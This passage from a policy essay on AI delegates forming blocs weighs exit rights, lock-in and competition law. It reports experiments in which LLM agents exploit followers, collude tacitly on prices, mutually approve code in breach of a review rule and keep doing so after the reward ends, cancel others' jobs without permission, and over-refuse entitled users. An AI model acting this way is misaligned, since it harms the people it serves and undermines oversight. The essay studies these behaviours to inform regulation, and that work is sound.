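Standard terms would make leaving easier. *E Uno Plures* (Tushnet 2025) suggests that countries negotiating a separation can save effort by using existing treaties as "off-the-shelf" models. Delegates could agree on standard exit terms with even less effort, and Ana could refuse to join any merger without them.

### How lock-in weakens the threat to leave

Buchanan's waiting periods make it harder to leave on a whim, but they give the people in charge longer to exploit a member who wants to go. The model behind Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations of shifting alliances shows how serious this problem is.

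In the model, a group has *m* members, one of whom leads. The members equally share a fixed overhead of 1 per round, so each member's share shrinks as the group grows. Each follower also loses 0.6 per round by giving up direct control of its affairs. The leader can exploit any follower by taking 0.4 from it per round. Nobody can leave for five rounds (the *lock-in*). After each round, the game has a 1% chance of ending.

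An agent on its own pays the full cost of 1. A follower in an honest group of *m* members pays 1/*m* + 0.6, which is at most 1 when *m* is at least 2.5. The smallest group worth joining therefore has three members.

The largest safe group depends on what the leader loses when a follower leaves. Suppose the leader exploits one follower for all five rounds. Its expected gain is 1.96, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. The follower then leaves and nobody replaces it, so the leader's share of the cost rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1), an increase of 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round over an expected 95.1 later rounds.

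If one follower left a group of seven, the leader would lose 95.1/42 = 2.26, which is more than it would gain from exploitation, so it doesn't exploit its followers. In a group of eight, it would lose only 95.1/56 = 1.70, which is less than it would gain, and in a group of 30 it would lose only about 0.11. Therefore, only groups of three to seven are both worth joining and safe from exploitation.

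For a lock-in of *L* rounds, the threat of exit restrains the leader if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ 0.99^*L* ÷ (0.4 × (1 − 0.99^*L*)).

A longer lock-in increases what the leader can take before the follower leaves, and reduces what it can expect to lose afterwards.

| Lock-in (rounds) | Largest group in which exit restrains the leader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 50 | 2 |
| Permanent | None |

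With a lock-in of 50 rounds, the largest safe group has two members, but nobody gains by following a leader in a group smaller than three. Once the lock-in reaches 35 rounds, no group is both safe and large enough for followers to gain. If the lock-in is permanent, followers can never leave, so the leader loses nothing by exploiting them all.

Followers must also notice when the leader is exploiting them. If an exploited follower had only a 50% chance of noticing and leaving, the largest safe group under a five-round lock-in would shrink from seven to five. Anthropic's office traders rated their deals equally fair whichever model had represented them, so Ana might easily miss a small loss.

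### What the simulated leaders did

The researchers then ran the game with 30 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each instructed to maximise its own payoffs. According to the formula, everyone could belong to a safe group only if the 30 agents formed between five and ten groups. Five runs began with one randomly chosen leader and 29 followers. In the other five, every agent started out independent and could volunteer to lead. Each run lasted 20 periods of five rounds.

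Exploited followers always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period, although they might later get a chance to return. Other members could leave voluntarily between periods.

At least two groups of three to seven members existed at once in 117 of the 200 periods. But these groups kept changing, and some grew to 14 members before breaking up. A group's size showed that the threat of exit should have restrained its leader, but not whether it did.

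| | Began with one leader | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with several groups of 3–7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| How often leaders exploited a follower, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |

The last row compares everyone's payoffs with what they would have got alone. In the runs that began with one leader, the leaders took more than the whole gain, so the followers were collectively worse off than if they had stayed alone. In the other runs, followers kept about 8% of the gain. Leaders took nearly all of the gain or more in both kinds of run, but with only five runs of each, the difference between them is suggestive at best.

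The researchers also gave the larger GPT-6 Sol the same decisions Luna had faced. Sol never led a group itself, so this compares the models' choices rather than whole societies. In 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol chose to exploit at least one more follower 41.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Luna. In groups of three to seven members, the rates were 31.5% for Sol and 20.8% for Luna. Both models were almost always willing to lead, so their willingness revealed little about how they would lead.

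Their written explanations suggest why they differed. When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna mostly mentioned the higher costs it would face after losing members, while Sol mostly mentioned that new or returning members could replace any who left. These explanations may not reveal the models' real reasons, but Sol did identify a weakness in the theory, because a threat to leave has little force if somebody else is waiting to join. A bloc with a steady supply of new members could therefore treat its existing ones badly even if they were free to go.

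### From shared costs to a full merger

These simulations assume self-interested leaders. A merged agent whose goal contains only its members' interests would use Ana's money only to serve them. It could still take from her whenever the others' gains outweighed her loss under the weights it gives each member. Her threat to leave would matter only to the extent that her leaving hurt the others, which might be very little in a large pool. The model's lesson about size therefore still applies, unless Ana contributes something the others can't easily replace.

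In other ways, the game makes leaving much easier than it would be in a full merger. Exploited followers always found out, and they could go back to acting alone on the same terms as before. They had no savings to recover, no shared memories to separate and no outdated delegate to repair. If leaders exploited followers this often when leaving was so easy, a right to leave probably won't be enough to protect the members of a full merger.

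But the followers also lacked some defences that real delegates could have. They couldn't take a leader to court, tell one another how they were treated, or agree to leave together. If all 29 followers in a group of 30 would leave when the leader exploited even one of them, then under a five-round lock-in the leader could gain at most 57 from exploitation and would lose about 92, so it would not exploit anyone. Under a ten-round lock-in, it could gain up to 111 by exploiting everyone and would lose only 87. A promise to leave together can therefore protect much larger groups, but only if the members can act on it soon enough.

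### Mergers with an end date

A merger could also end automatically on a fixed date unless each member renewed it. Ana could then leave without proving that the agent had wronged her or persuading anyone to release her. The agent would need her consent again, which would give it a reason to serve her well if the others valued her resources.

The term must be long enough to recover the resources used to set up the merger. If setup takes 15 units and the merger saves 10 a year, that means at least 18 months. Ben's charger might take several years to recover its cost. But in the model, a longer lock-in gives the leader more reason to exploit its followers, so some mergers may have no term that is both long enough to be worthwhile and short enough to be safe. Compensation can make a shorter term workable, for example if Ana had to pay Ben for the unused value of his charger when she left.

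An end date also works only if Ana could manage without the merged agent. The agent might neglect her old delegate until she had no practical choice but to renew. To guard against this, the terms could require the old delegate to run her affairs for one week every year. If it failed, she would find out while she still had time to fix it.

An end date also doesn't guarantee that the merger will end. A merged agent that could do more for its combined goal by continuing would have a reason to prevent its own expiry. Even if it did expire, it could spend Ana's savings on its last day. Like any other promise by a merged agent, the end date must either be part of the agent's goal or be enforced by a strong outsider, so a temporary merger is safest while such outsiders still exist.

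Members could also merge in stages. Ana might pool her parking for a year, then her household bills, and add her savings only if all had gone well. This would limit her early losses and give her a track record to judge. But an agent's good conduct with parking money is weak evidence of how it would handle everything she owns, and an agent that meant to cheat her would do best to wait for the savings. Her alternatives to staying might also get worse at each stage if she came to depend on the agent. To avoid bargaining from that weaker position, she could agree the terms of every stage at the start and keep the right to stop.

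Letting people join in stages instead can create a different problem. In one of Heitzig's examples, four firms can combine to raise their prices. The least efficient firm makes 4.31 if all four combine at once, but 4.97 if the other three combine first and it joins later. Each member may then prefer to let the others go first, whereas a bloc that rewards early joiners creates a race to sign.

Staged merging still leaves Ana the most control, as long as she isn't obliged to reach the last stage. She could stop while she still had a capable delegate and enough money to live on even if the merged agent never returned the rest.

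## Competition law for coalitions of delegates

Keeping some money out of a merger protects Ana, but not the people outside it who have to deal with the resulting bloc. Governments have restricted combinations of companies for more than a century, partly to protect such outsiders, and could apply similar rules to delegates.

*Competition law*, which Americans call antitrust, has two main tools. The first is a ban on certain agreements between businesses that stay separate. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that consumers share. The second is merger review. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the EU Merger Regulation lets the European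 Commission block mergers that would significantly impede competition.

Merging can make illegal coordination legal. Two driveway owners who agree to charge £10 are fixing prices, but if one owner buys both driveways and charges £10 for each, there is no price agreement, and a court can only consider whether the purchase was lawful. Some economic historians think American manufacturers responded to the Sherman Act of 1890 by merging. More than 1,800 firms disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904. A strict ban on coalitions of delegates, combined with weak merger rules, could similarly push delegates into full mergers, which are harder to reverse.

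### When is a merger too large?

US authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A market with only one firm scores 10,000. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises this index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30%. The firms can try to rebut this presumption.

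Suppose ten equal blocs of delegates rent out all the parking in a city. Each contributes 10² = 100 points, so the index is 1,000. A merger between blocs with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points, so merging two of these blocs adds 200.

| Mergers in pairs | Blocs left | Index | Presumed illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | |
| 1 | 9 | 1,200 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 1,400 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 1,600 | No |
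| 4 | 6 | 1,800 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 2,000 | Yes |

The fourth merger raises the index to exactly 1,800. The presumption applies only above that level, so it covers only the fifth merger. If one bloc did all the buying instead, it could take over two others and reach exactly 30% of the market. Its third takeover would raise the index from 1,600 to 2,200 and fail both tests.

The authorities first used these index thresholds in 1982, raised them in 2010 and went back to them in December 2023, under Joe Biden. The 2023 guidelines still apply, and Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* criticises Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Donald Trump, for keeping them. In January 2026 an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI deals (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). The guidelines don't bind judges,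 and Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts had mostly cited them for principles also found in earlier versions.

The European Commission plans to finish its own new merger guidelines by the end of 2026. Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies* describes a draft that makes efficiency gains central to the assessment. Merging delegates would certainly claim such gains, since their main reason to merge is to save resources.

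### Blocs that the index would miss

A bloc could grow very large through mergers that each barely raise the index. If a bloc with 40% of the market recruits someone with 0.0001% of it, the index rises by 0.008 points. The bloc could recruit a hundred thousand such people one at a time, and no single addition would raise the index by anywhere near 100 points. US authorities can examine a series of acquisitions together, but someone who joins a bloc may be choosing a better service, and competition law generally lets firms grow by attracting customers.

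The index also measures one market at a time. If a single owner bought Dai's toll road and garage, the index would stay at 10,000 in both markets. A bloc with a tenth of every market in the country would look harmless in each one, although it might be the most powerful organisation in the country.

Authorities might not hear about a merger of delegates. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that companies generally have to notify the US government only of deals worth more than $133.9 million, and must then wait 30 days before completing them. If 10,000 people each put $50,000 into a jointly built successor, it would control $500 million, but each person's stake would be far below the threshold. If the venture weren't a corporation, its founders would have to notify the government only if one of them would control it. Delegates that merely rewrote their goals to the same compromise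 would have no transfer to report.

The authorities can challenge a deal years later, even if nobody had to report it. But the FTC's case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 did not come to trial until April 2025. A judge ruled for the company that November, and the FTC has appealed. After such a long delay, it might be impossible to separate the members of a merged agent.

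### Are Krier's residents a cartel?

In Krier's example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the delegates of 10,000 residents combine "in a nanosecond" to name one non-negotiable price for accepting the pollution. Krier calls this a digital union, but it also resembles a cartel, because 10,000 sellers have agreed on a price.

Whether the agreement does harm depends on whether the factory needs everyone's consent. Suppose the extra emissions would do £3 million of damage and are worth between £0 and £12 million to the factory, with every amount equally likely. The factory needs consent from two streets if the fumes would affect both equally, but from only one if it could build its chimney beside either street and affect only that one. The table shows what happens if the streets know only the range of possible values and set their prices to maximise their average gain.

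| The factory needs consent from | Separate prices | One joint price |
|---|---|---|
| Both streets | £9 million in total, and it goes ahead 25% of the time | £7.5 million, and it goes ahead 37.5% of the time |
| Either street | £3 million, and it goes ahead 75% of the time | £7.5 million, and it goes ahead 37.5% of the time |

If the factory needs consent from both streets, a joint price is lower than the total of two separate prices and everyone gains, as with the toll road and the garage. If 10,000 residents each had a veto and set a separate price, the factory would go ahead less than once in 10,000 times. But when the factory needs only one of the two streets, a joint price stops them from undercutting each other, as in a cartel. Krier's coalition is therefore valuable if the fumes reach everyone, but a pact between all the neighbourhoods where the factory might move would be much harder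 to defend.

US competition law exempts some groups of sellers, but these exemptions don't fit the residents well. The Clayton Act, which states that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", and later laws let employees bargain as a group, but the residents are selling permission to pollute, not their labour. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers sell their produce together, provided their association either gives each member one vote or limits its dividends to 8% a year. The association must also do at least half its business with members, and the Secretary of Agriculture can intervene if it raises prices unduly.

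Legislators could write a similar exemption for delegates. Equal votes would stop the richest members from controlling a bloc, and an official could intervene if the bloc overcharged. But the farmers' exemption has no fixed limit on size, so copying it would be a poor way, by itself, to keep power divided.

The residents have much more freedom if they ask the government to act. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that railways could campaign together for laws that would hurt road hauliers, even if that was their only purpose. The residents could likewise campaign for a ban on the emissions. But political aims don't protect every joint refusal. In 1990 the court ruled against about a hundred lawyers in Washington who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. It did so because the lawyers were fixing the price of their own services. A coalition that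 demands £7.5 million is more like the lawyers than the railways.

Because political association is protected, competition law doesn't apply to a bloc of 51 voters out of 100 that always votes together, even though such a bloc can do far more damage than an agreement on parking prices.

### High prices without an agreement

Enforcing the ban on agreements also requires proof that there was one. Sellers usually break no law when they keep prices high just by watching each other, which economists call *tacit collusion*. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed that language models can do this without instructions to collude.

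*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4 set prices over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, but they couldn't talk to each other. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions, both of which told the models to maximise long-run profit. Prices ended above the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. They were higher when the instruction warned against undermining profitability than when it mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Some exceeded the price a monopolist would choose.

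Real sellers differ more than two copies of one model do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar game, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" seller was told to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one focused on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
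| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data than the other | 7% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and type of program weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. A city with one very capable delegate and many ordinary ones might therefore see more collusion than the variety of its delegates would lead us to expect. Adding sellers eventually reduced collusion, though three sellers colluded more than two.

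How people deploy a model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a game where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They found that models could keep prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. When models instead saw summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plans only occasionally, their prices moved towards the competitive level. An authority that checked only which model each seller used would miss these differences in deployment.

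### What holds the prices up?

A cartel normally lasts because its members punish anyone who cheats. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether AI sellers do this. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round, and compared how its rival behaved in the copy and in the original.

Only one of the nine untrained pricing agents punished the price cut. Most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. The untrained agents' high prices often came from crude habits, such as picking similar numbers regardless of the currency's value. Training could produce something closer to a real cartel. A small model trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match price cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable.

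The distinction affects the remedy, because a single newcomer that cuts its price may bring prices down if nobody punishes the cut. Garra tested such a newcomer in a smaller version of Fish's game, using DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared it with two other remedies. The results below are for the instruction that had led to higher prices, on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

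| Remedy | Index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning that somebody is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | 0.08 |
| A third seller that sets random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The last figure uses a new competitive benchmark because a third seller changes the market. Garra ran each version only seven times for each instruction, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the damages worked even though the models never learned the formula and saw only their reduced profits. This suggests that an authority could influence delegates without persuading them.

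Collusion that has already formed may be harder to break up. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's computer code. A rule required them to read a complete log of the other agent's work before approving its code, but the logs were too long to send. The agents got points for correct verdicts, so approving good work without the log usually earned points. New agents at first refused to approve work without the log, but over time many pairs began to do so. Cahyono saved 45 such pairs, 15 from each of three models, and tried to make them stop.

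After being told that the reward had ended, both agents still approved in 56% of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 97% with Gemini and 100% with DeepSeek. Replacing one agent stopped the joint approvals only when there was no reward. With the reward still running, half of the GPT-6 Luna pairs with one new agent resumed within five rounds, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. When the replacement was a different model, 69 of 90 pairs resumed. Wiping both agents' memories stopped the joint approvals in every pair. Removing the limit on message length did too, because it let the agents obey the rule.

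This was a test of rule-breaking rather than prices, and Cahyono's pilot studies of markets produced no usable results. Still, it is a reason not to rely on removing one bad member from a bloc. Wiping every delegate's memory might work, but Ana's delegate would lose most of its information about her.

None of these agents could make binding contracts or read each other's code. Delegates that could do so might overcome the differences that weakened collusion in Keppo's experiments, for example by paying a short-sighted member to stay or by sharing data with an uninformed one. The law makes this harder because agreements that break Article 101 are void, so a cartel can't sue a member that undercuts it. Many authorities also offer immunity to the first member that confesses. However, delegates that can inspect each other well wouldn't need a court to enforce the cartel, and they could check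 that nobody was planning to confess.

### New laws on pricing algorithms

The main American case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a company that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department and several states accused it of collecting private data from competing landlords and using it to help them all keep rents high. The landlords didn't need to talk to each other because they shared an adviser. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents unless the data was at least a year old. It would also accept a monitor, without admitting wrongdoing.

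States have gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents, and California passed a law against using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers any industry and also forbids pressuring someone to accept the algorithm's price. In February 2026 the federal authorities asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, including algorithmic pricing and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

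These rules could apply quite directly to a company that supplies many people's delegates. If it used every driveway owner's private minimum price to advise all the others, it would be doing much the same thing the government accused RealPage of doing. Keppo and colleagues think their results support the case, since collusion was weaker when one seller had less data. But their sellers had unequal access to data, while the settlement would take private data away from every landlord who uses the software, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that doing so will weaken collusion.

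A law against sharing data through one adviser also wouldn't stop delegates that learn to keep prices high from public prices alone, as Fish's models did.

### Rules written for delegates

A *size cap* would be the simplest new rule. For example, the law could bar any bloc from controlling more than 30% of the resources in any market, or more than some smaller share of a country's total wealth. This would cover blocs that grow one member at a time or spread across many markets. A cap on the number of members wouldn't be enough, because a few very rich people could still form a powerful bloc.

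A cap can also weaken the people it should protect. In the earlier race to sign, a bloc with 40 units faced six delegates with 10 each. If the bloc ignored a cap of 30 and the others obeyed it, they could form two groups of 30 but not the single group of 60 that would outweigh the bloc. Regulators could exempt defensive alliances, but then every alliance would claim to be defensive.

Requiring *notice* before a merger would give outsiders time to respond. With a 30-day wait, those six delegates could sign their own pact before the bloc recruited anyone. But regulators couldn't review every alliance. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*, calculates from preliminary figures that US companies reported 2,555 deals in the year to September 2026. If ten million people each joined fifty alliances a year and the average alliance had 40 members, regulators would have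 12.5 million alliances to review. The duty to give notice would have to be limited to arrangements that are large, permanent or hard to leave. Flash coalitions could go ahead at once, as long as they dissolved afterwards.

A *ban on exclusive membership* looks more promising. A group could offer everyone's consent at a joint price, but each member could also sell theirs separately. If the factory needed only one of the two streets, either could undercut the £7.5 million offer, and competition would push the price back towards £3 million. If it needed both, a street would gain nothing by selling separately, because the factory could always buy the package. The rule would break up the harmful coalition and leave the useful one alone. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole found in 2004 that a similar rule can separate good from bad patent pools, which are groups of companies that license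 their patents together.

Music licensing provides a precedent. The American society ASCAP licenses millions of songs as a package, but a settlement with the government lets its members license their own songs directly. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, expect AI agents to negotiate such licences for individual creators, and list collusion among the agents as a danger. They propose combining legal rules, technical standards and human oversight. This ban would also need some supervision, because members could secretly promise not to undercut the group. The ban also does nothing about members who prefer to stay, such as people who profit from a bloc that exploits outsiders.

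*Required diversity* would limit how many people's delegates could run on one company's models. This would reduce the risk of one supplier steering them all, but the experiments suggest it would do less against collusion. Cahyono's agents resumed colluding with newcomers from other companies, and mixing large and small models didn't reduce collusion in Keppo's market. Pairing a language model with a simpler kind of learning program did reduce it, as did differences in patience and data. But a regulator could create those differences only by making some people's delegates worse, since a simple pricing program can't do most of a delegate's work, and few people would accept a short-sighted delegate to lower prices in general.

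### A bloc larger than its regulator

Current enforcement works because the government is much stronger than the companies it sues. In December 2026 the FTC and a group of states sued to stop the uniform supplier Cintas from buying its main rival, UniFirst, for $5.5 billion. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the merged company would have more than half of the national market (*Attorney General Ellison sues to block Cintas-UniFirst merger*, 2026). Cintas says the deal is legal, but both companies agreed to an order that stops them from completing it until the court rules. They have little choice, because they couldn't ignore a judge and carry on doing business.

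A bloc that controlled a large part of the economy might be able to choose whether to obey competition law. The maximum US penalty for failing to report a merger is $54,540 a day, or about $20 million a year. A bloc that gained $100 million a year from an unreported merger could pay the penalty and keep $80 million. Larger fines would solve that problem only if somebody could collect them. A judge could order the merged agent to split up, but the order would have little effect if the agent controlled the computers, bank accounts and security systems that officials needed to enforce it.

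A bloc could also take over its regulators by political means, and competition law does little to prevent this. A recent Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A bloc that could win a presidential election would therefore gain influence over both federal antitrust agencies. States, customers and competitors can also bring their own cases, and foreign governments can restrict a bloc's business in their countries. Capturing all of these enforcers would be harder, though a bloc with members everywhere might still manage it.

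Governments would therefore have to limit blocs while they were still fairly small. The usual thresholds are meant to prevent high prices, and a bloc could stay below them in every market and still grow too strong to control. A better limit would be based on how a bloc's total resources compare with what the state and everyone outside the bloc could use against it. Regulators would have to enforce this limit before the bloc had harmed anyone, and the bloc's members would probably object because they might be getting very good deals.

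## What is gained and lost when one agent serves everyone

Exit rights, competition law and strict duties of loyalty are ways to keep power divided, but some people doubt whether power should be divided. One reader of OpenAI's early emails thought that giving everyone an exclusively loyal AI would cause coordination problems and could let power concentrate again, because owners of robotics and manufacturing companies could build on their head start. Even if power stayed equal, the reader argued, the agents would commit to serving the aggregate of everyone's interests, since that is how to reach a Pareto-optimal bargain. The reader concluded that it would be safer to build AI to serve the aggregate from the start.

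This would avoid the race to sign, and developers could choose more equal weights than rich and poor principals would reach by bargaining. But the developers would be choosing for everybody, and nobody would have a delegate to check that choice. The reader also conceded that such an AI might serve fashionable values that no human authentically holds. Separate delegates can merge later if that proves worthwhile, whereas people who start with one common agent may never get separate ones. Starting with one common agent therefore makes sense only if a period with many separate delegates would be very dangerous.

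### How much better one agent does

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what people currently lose by having separate agents. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where several people need the same limited thing. Researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing, programmers wait for the same machines to test their code before a deadline, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups place a joint food order or book a trip. In each scenario, either one agent received everyone's requests or each person had their own agent. Each request on its own was easy enough for the models, so any difference between the two arrangements should mostly reflect coordination.

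The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot also got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
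| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, one group member made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents.

Separate agents failed in different ways. When they shared a computing budget, many did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, although the group usually scored higher when they did. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

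The researchers also tested fixes that let everyone keep their own agent. For the computing budget, they added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. In the clinic, they gave the agents stricter instructions about booking urgent patients. For the group orders, they blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning the scenarios rescued about 46%. Much of the gap therefore came from poor organisation, which people can improve without a merger.

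The comparison also favours the single agent in some ways. Two of the settings measure the group's total value, which is what a merged agent would maximise, so a researcher with low-priority jobs might still prefer a separate agent. The study's researchers wrote all the requests, so nobody could exaggerate to get more.

A common goal doesn't guarantee good organisation either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found that agents working together on software and consulting tasks were less likely than a single agent to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as somebody else's job. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, but having the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. This supports Hanson's point about the two ambulance crews. Forty delegates that merged by adopting the same goal but stayed on forty computers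 might have the same trouble.

A single agent has its own weaknesses. Developers have mostly trained language models to serve one user at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 26 models serving several users. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 94% of instructions correctly when the users' requests were compatible and 87% when they conflicted. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting private information fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often refused people who were entitled to the information. Better models will probably reduce both these problems and those of separate agents, so today's experiments are weak evidence about which arrangement would work better for the delegates Dai has in mind.

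### Goods that everyone values a little

A different argument for acting together would apply even to perfectly capable delegates. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for such a *moral public good* alone, but everyone could gain if they all paid.

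Suppose forty neighbours have £100 each. One of them, Ana, values a pound spent on herself at 1 and a pound spent on fighting poverty abroad at 0.05, whoever spends it. The other 39 feel the same way. If they all spend their money on themselves, each scores 100, but if they all give it away, the £4,000 is worth 200 to each. Everyone therefore prefers a deal to no deal, although, as with the clean-air promises, each would do better still if they kept their money while the others gave theirs.

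The result also depends on how many people control the money.

| Who controls the £4,000 | Spent on fighting poverty |
|---|---|
| One person | £0 |
| Ten people who make the best deal they can | £0 |
| Forty people with no deal | £0 |
| Forty people who make the best deal they can | £4,000 |

With ten people, each pound given away is worth only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the group, less than the 1 it is worth to its owner. The deal benefits them only if more than 20 people share the money. If people care a thousand or a million times more about their private projects than about the shared good, a deal makes sense only when thousands or millions of them share power. This is why Forethought favours distributing power widely.

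The same essay warns against highly fragmented government, because a government is needed to stop people from keeping their money while others pay. Delegates could sign a contract that takes effect only if all forty join, but a single refusal would void it. If 36 signatures were enough, each delegate would have a reason to hold out and let 36 others sign. The problem might be worse if delegates can read each other's goals. Ana could have hers altered so that it no longer cared about poverty, and the organisers, seeing that it would never agree to pay, would make a deal without her. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can fully solve this, and prefers a government that taxes people to fund what they vote for.

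That isn't an argument for a merger, since people can pay taxes and keep their own delegates. Even a merged agent might not fund the shared good. In the example, it would fund it only if no member had more than 5% of the total weight. If a member had more, a pound spent on that member's private projects would add more to the combined goal than a pound spent on fighting poverty.

Forethought is quite uncertain about this. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good each pound does, so a deal wouldn't make them give more. If people's private wants are large but limited, a single ruler might spend more on the shared good, because only one person's wants would have to be met first. People might also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment, or they might prefer a smaller deal. Someone who cares 100 times more about their own nation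 than about humanity would do better in a deal with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Moral public goods could therefore be a reason to form national blocs.

### What trade between different values can secure

People with different values can also gain by trading. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider how much value such trades could preserve. They don't expect most people to reach the same moral views, even with superintelligent advisers, so they put more hope in compromise.

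Trade works best when people want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in our galaxy, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it with little sacrifice, a minority that cared a lot could offer them something in return for doing so. The same resources can sometimes serve two values, as in a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

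But trade achieves little when two groups always want more resources and have specific uses for them. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade also can't advance a view that nobody with power holds, which is another reason to avoid concentrating power. And a majority could ban something that only a minority values, even if the minority would have given up a lot to keep it.

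Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if suffering matters much more than happiness, a world where people carried out even a few such threats could lose most of its value. They are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

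The best reason to want a merger is probably that members would no longer have separate agents to threaten each other with. The merged agent could still arrange the compromises that separate agents would negotiate. But threats made before the merger could have affected how much weight it gives each member's interests, and it could impose a ban the majority wants without anyone's agreement.

### Why separate agents are worth some waste

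Separate agents limit how far a mistake can spread. Suppose any agent has a 5% chance of seriously misunderstanding the people it serves. If forty people each have an independent delegate, about two will be badly served, and the other 38 will have agents that can notice and help. If one agent serves all forty, there is a 95% chance that nobody is badly served and a 5% chance that everybody is. The average number of people badly served is two in both cases, but when the shared agent fails, nobody has a working agent that can help. Delegates that all run on the same model lose much of this advantage, because they may all misunderstand people in the same way.

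A merged agent could use thousands of copies of itself to check its work. The copies could catch mistakes of fact, such as a wrong address, but they would judge everything else by the same goal. If the builders had forgotten to include people's wish to make their own decisions, every copy would approve a plan that ignored that wish. Only someone with a different goal would object, and the objection would matter only if they had enough power to insist.

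Disagreement makes groups less efficient. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams of AI agents tend to average the views of experts and non-experts instead of trusting the experts, and that teams that do this more perform worse. But averaging also makes teams more robust against members trying to mislead them. A team that always followed its best expert would have little protection if that expert turned out to be hostile.

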